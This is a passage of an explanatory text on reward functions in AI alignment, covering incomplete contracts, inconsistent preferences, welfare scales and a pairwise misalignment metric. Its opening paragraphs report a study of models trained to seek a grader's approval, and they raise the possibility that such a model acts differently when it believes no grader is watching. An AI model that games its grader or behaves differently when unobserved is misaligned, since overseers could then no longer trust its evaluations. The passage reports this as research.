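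To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one to please users. The method identified the first two in all four tests, but the third in only one. In the other three tests, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model. Another possibility is that the documents favour the grader. If so, the absolute gaps are too high, but the growth from early to late versions is still informative because every version read the same documents. The evidence on growth comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and o3's later safety training may have changed its behaviour.

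A model like this resembles the AI in an assistance game, except that the grader has taken the user's place. Its goal is better described as "whatever the grader rewards" than as a fixed list of valued events. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The two models might act very differently if they believed no grader was present.

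### Preferences that don't fit

A person may have no complete reward function to infer, even for a perfect observer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that covers every possible event, which real contracts almost never do. A farmer's contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may not mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Law and custom supply the missing terms, and both sides would expect the farmer to be excused if a hurricane destroyed the crop and the buyer to owe nothing for rotten peas.

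Surrounding norms help people fill gaps in a contract, but an AI with only a reward function has no such help. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for the same reasons people leave them in contracts, because they can't think of everything, adding detail takes work, and they don't know how to express some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They suggest building AI that can fill gaps as people do, by working out what the norms imply. People also leave some contract terms open deliberately, so that they can renegotiate or let a court decide once more is known. Designers can similarly plan to revise a reward function.

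Modelling an agent's goals as a fixed, known reward function is an idealisation. The model's warnings about incomplete proxies still largely hold, since the proofs apply whenever designers have left something out. Its guarantees are less secure, because a proof that an AI will do well by a stated reward function doesn't cover what that function omits.

A reward function also has to rank every pair of outcomes. Someone may be unable to choose between a job in the city and one by the sea, and still be unable to choose if the city job pays £100 more. If the two jobs had the same value, the extra £100 would decide the choice. A set of reward functions can represent this person, who prefers one job to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. An AI could handle the set much as it handles uncertainty about a hidden reward, but further observation would not single out one function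 as the true one.

Preferences can change with time too. Skalse and Abate point to extensive evidence that people discount the future less steeply as it gets further away. Someone might prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but also prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. No constant daily discount factor γ fits both choices, because the first requires 110γ to be below 100 and the second requires it to be above 100. Both choices fit if money t days away is worth 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its face value. The £100 today is then worth 100 and the £110 tomorrow 91.7, while the £100 in 30 days is worth 14.3 and the £110 in 31 days 15.3. After 30 days, this person will change their mind and take the £100. One can still use reward functions by treating the person's present and future selves as two players whose interests partly conflict, but an AI then has to decide which of them to serve.

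### Adding up different people's rewards

Measuring welfare requires everyone's rewards to be on the same scale. Multiplying the first player's payoffs in the donation game by 10 doesn't change that player's preferences, but it does change which outcome has the highest total.

| Outcome | Original total | Total with first player's payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 2 + 2 = 4 | 20 + 2 = 22 |
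| Only the first gives | −1 + 3 = 2 | −10 + 3 = −7 |
| Only the second gives | 3 − 1 = 2 | 30 − 1 = 29 |
| Neither gives | 0 | 0 |

An AI that maximised the new total would make the second player give and let the first keep everything. The choice of scale affects any claim about how much welfare the players lose or how much of their rewards they must share, but not the equilibrium or the fact that both players prefer mutual giving to mutual withholding.

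Money offers a common scale, but it isn't neutral. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that an ideal competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, which gives little weight to those who start with little. They also argue, citing the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, that people's own assessments of their welfare are not enough to determine a coherent total. Someone has to judge which values to pursue, so any total will be misaligned with some people's values.

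### Counting conflicts instead

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, avoid adding up rewards. They ask how likely it is that two members of a population, human or AI, have conflicting goals in a particular "problem area", such as grocery shopping. For each pair of agents, c is the probability that their goals conflict, and w₁ and w₂ are numbers from 0 to 1 for how much each agent cares about the area. The population's misalignment in that area is

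average over all pairs of c × √(w₁w₂)

The overall score is the average of these scores over all areas. If everyone cares fully and different goals always conflict, it is the chance that two randomly chosen agents have different goals. If ten agents are divided equally between two goals, 25 of the 45 pairs conflict, so the score is 0.56. If nine share a goal and one has a different goal, 9 pairs conflict and the score is 0.2.

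In one simulation, Kierans and colleagues gave agents goals at random and varied the number of possible goals, G. As the population grew, the misalignment score approached (G − 1)/G, which is 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four.

They also applied the formula to a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. The misalignment score was 0.09 for groceries, where all three gain from a quick and convenient order, but 0.42 for household goods, where the system encourages impulse purchases that the customer wants to avoid. The overall score was 0.26. Separate scores show that the same AI can serve a person well in one area and badly in another, which a single distance between reward functions would hide.

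But the formula still requires comparisons between people. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and a weight of 0.6 for the customer and 0.7 for the retailer in household goods means something only if both are on the same scale. A low weight can also hide a serious conflict. In a simulation of self-driving cars and pedestrians, the overall score stayed low at almost every mix of the two, even when their goals conflicted completely, because the agents gave most areas low weights.

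The formula weights every agent equally, so a recommender system that serves a million customers counts the same as any one of them. It also omits what the agents could gain by compromising. Two agents with conflicting goals get the same score whether a deal would benefit both of them or neither, so predicting how much they would lose from the conflict still requires something like a payoff table.
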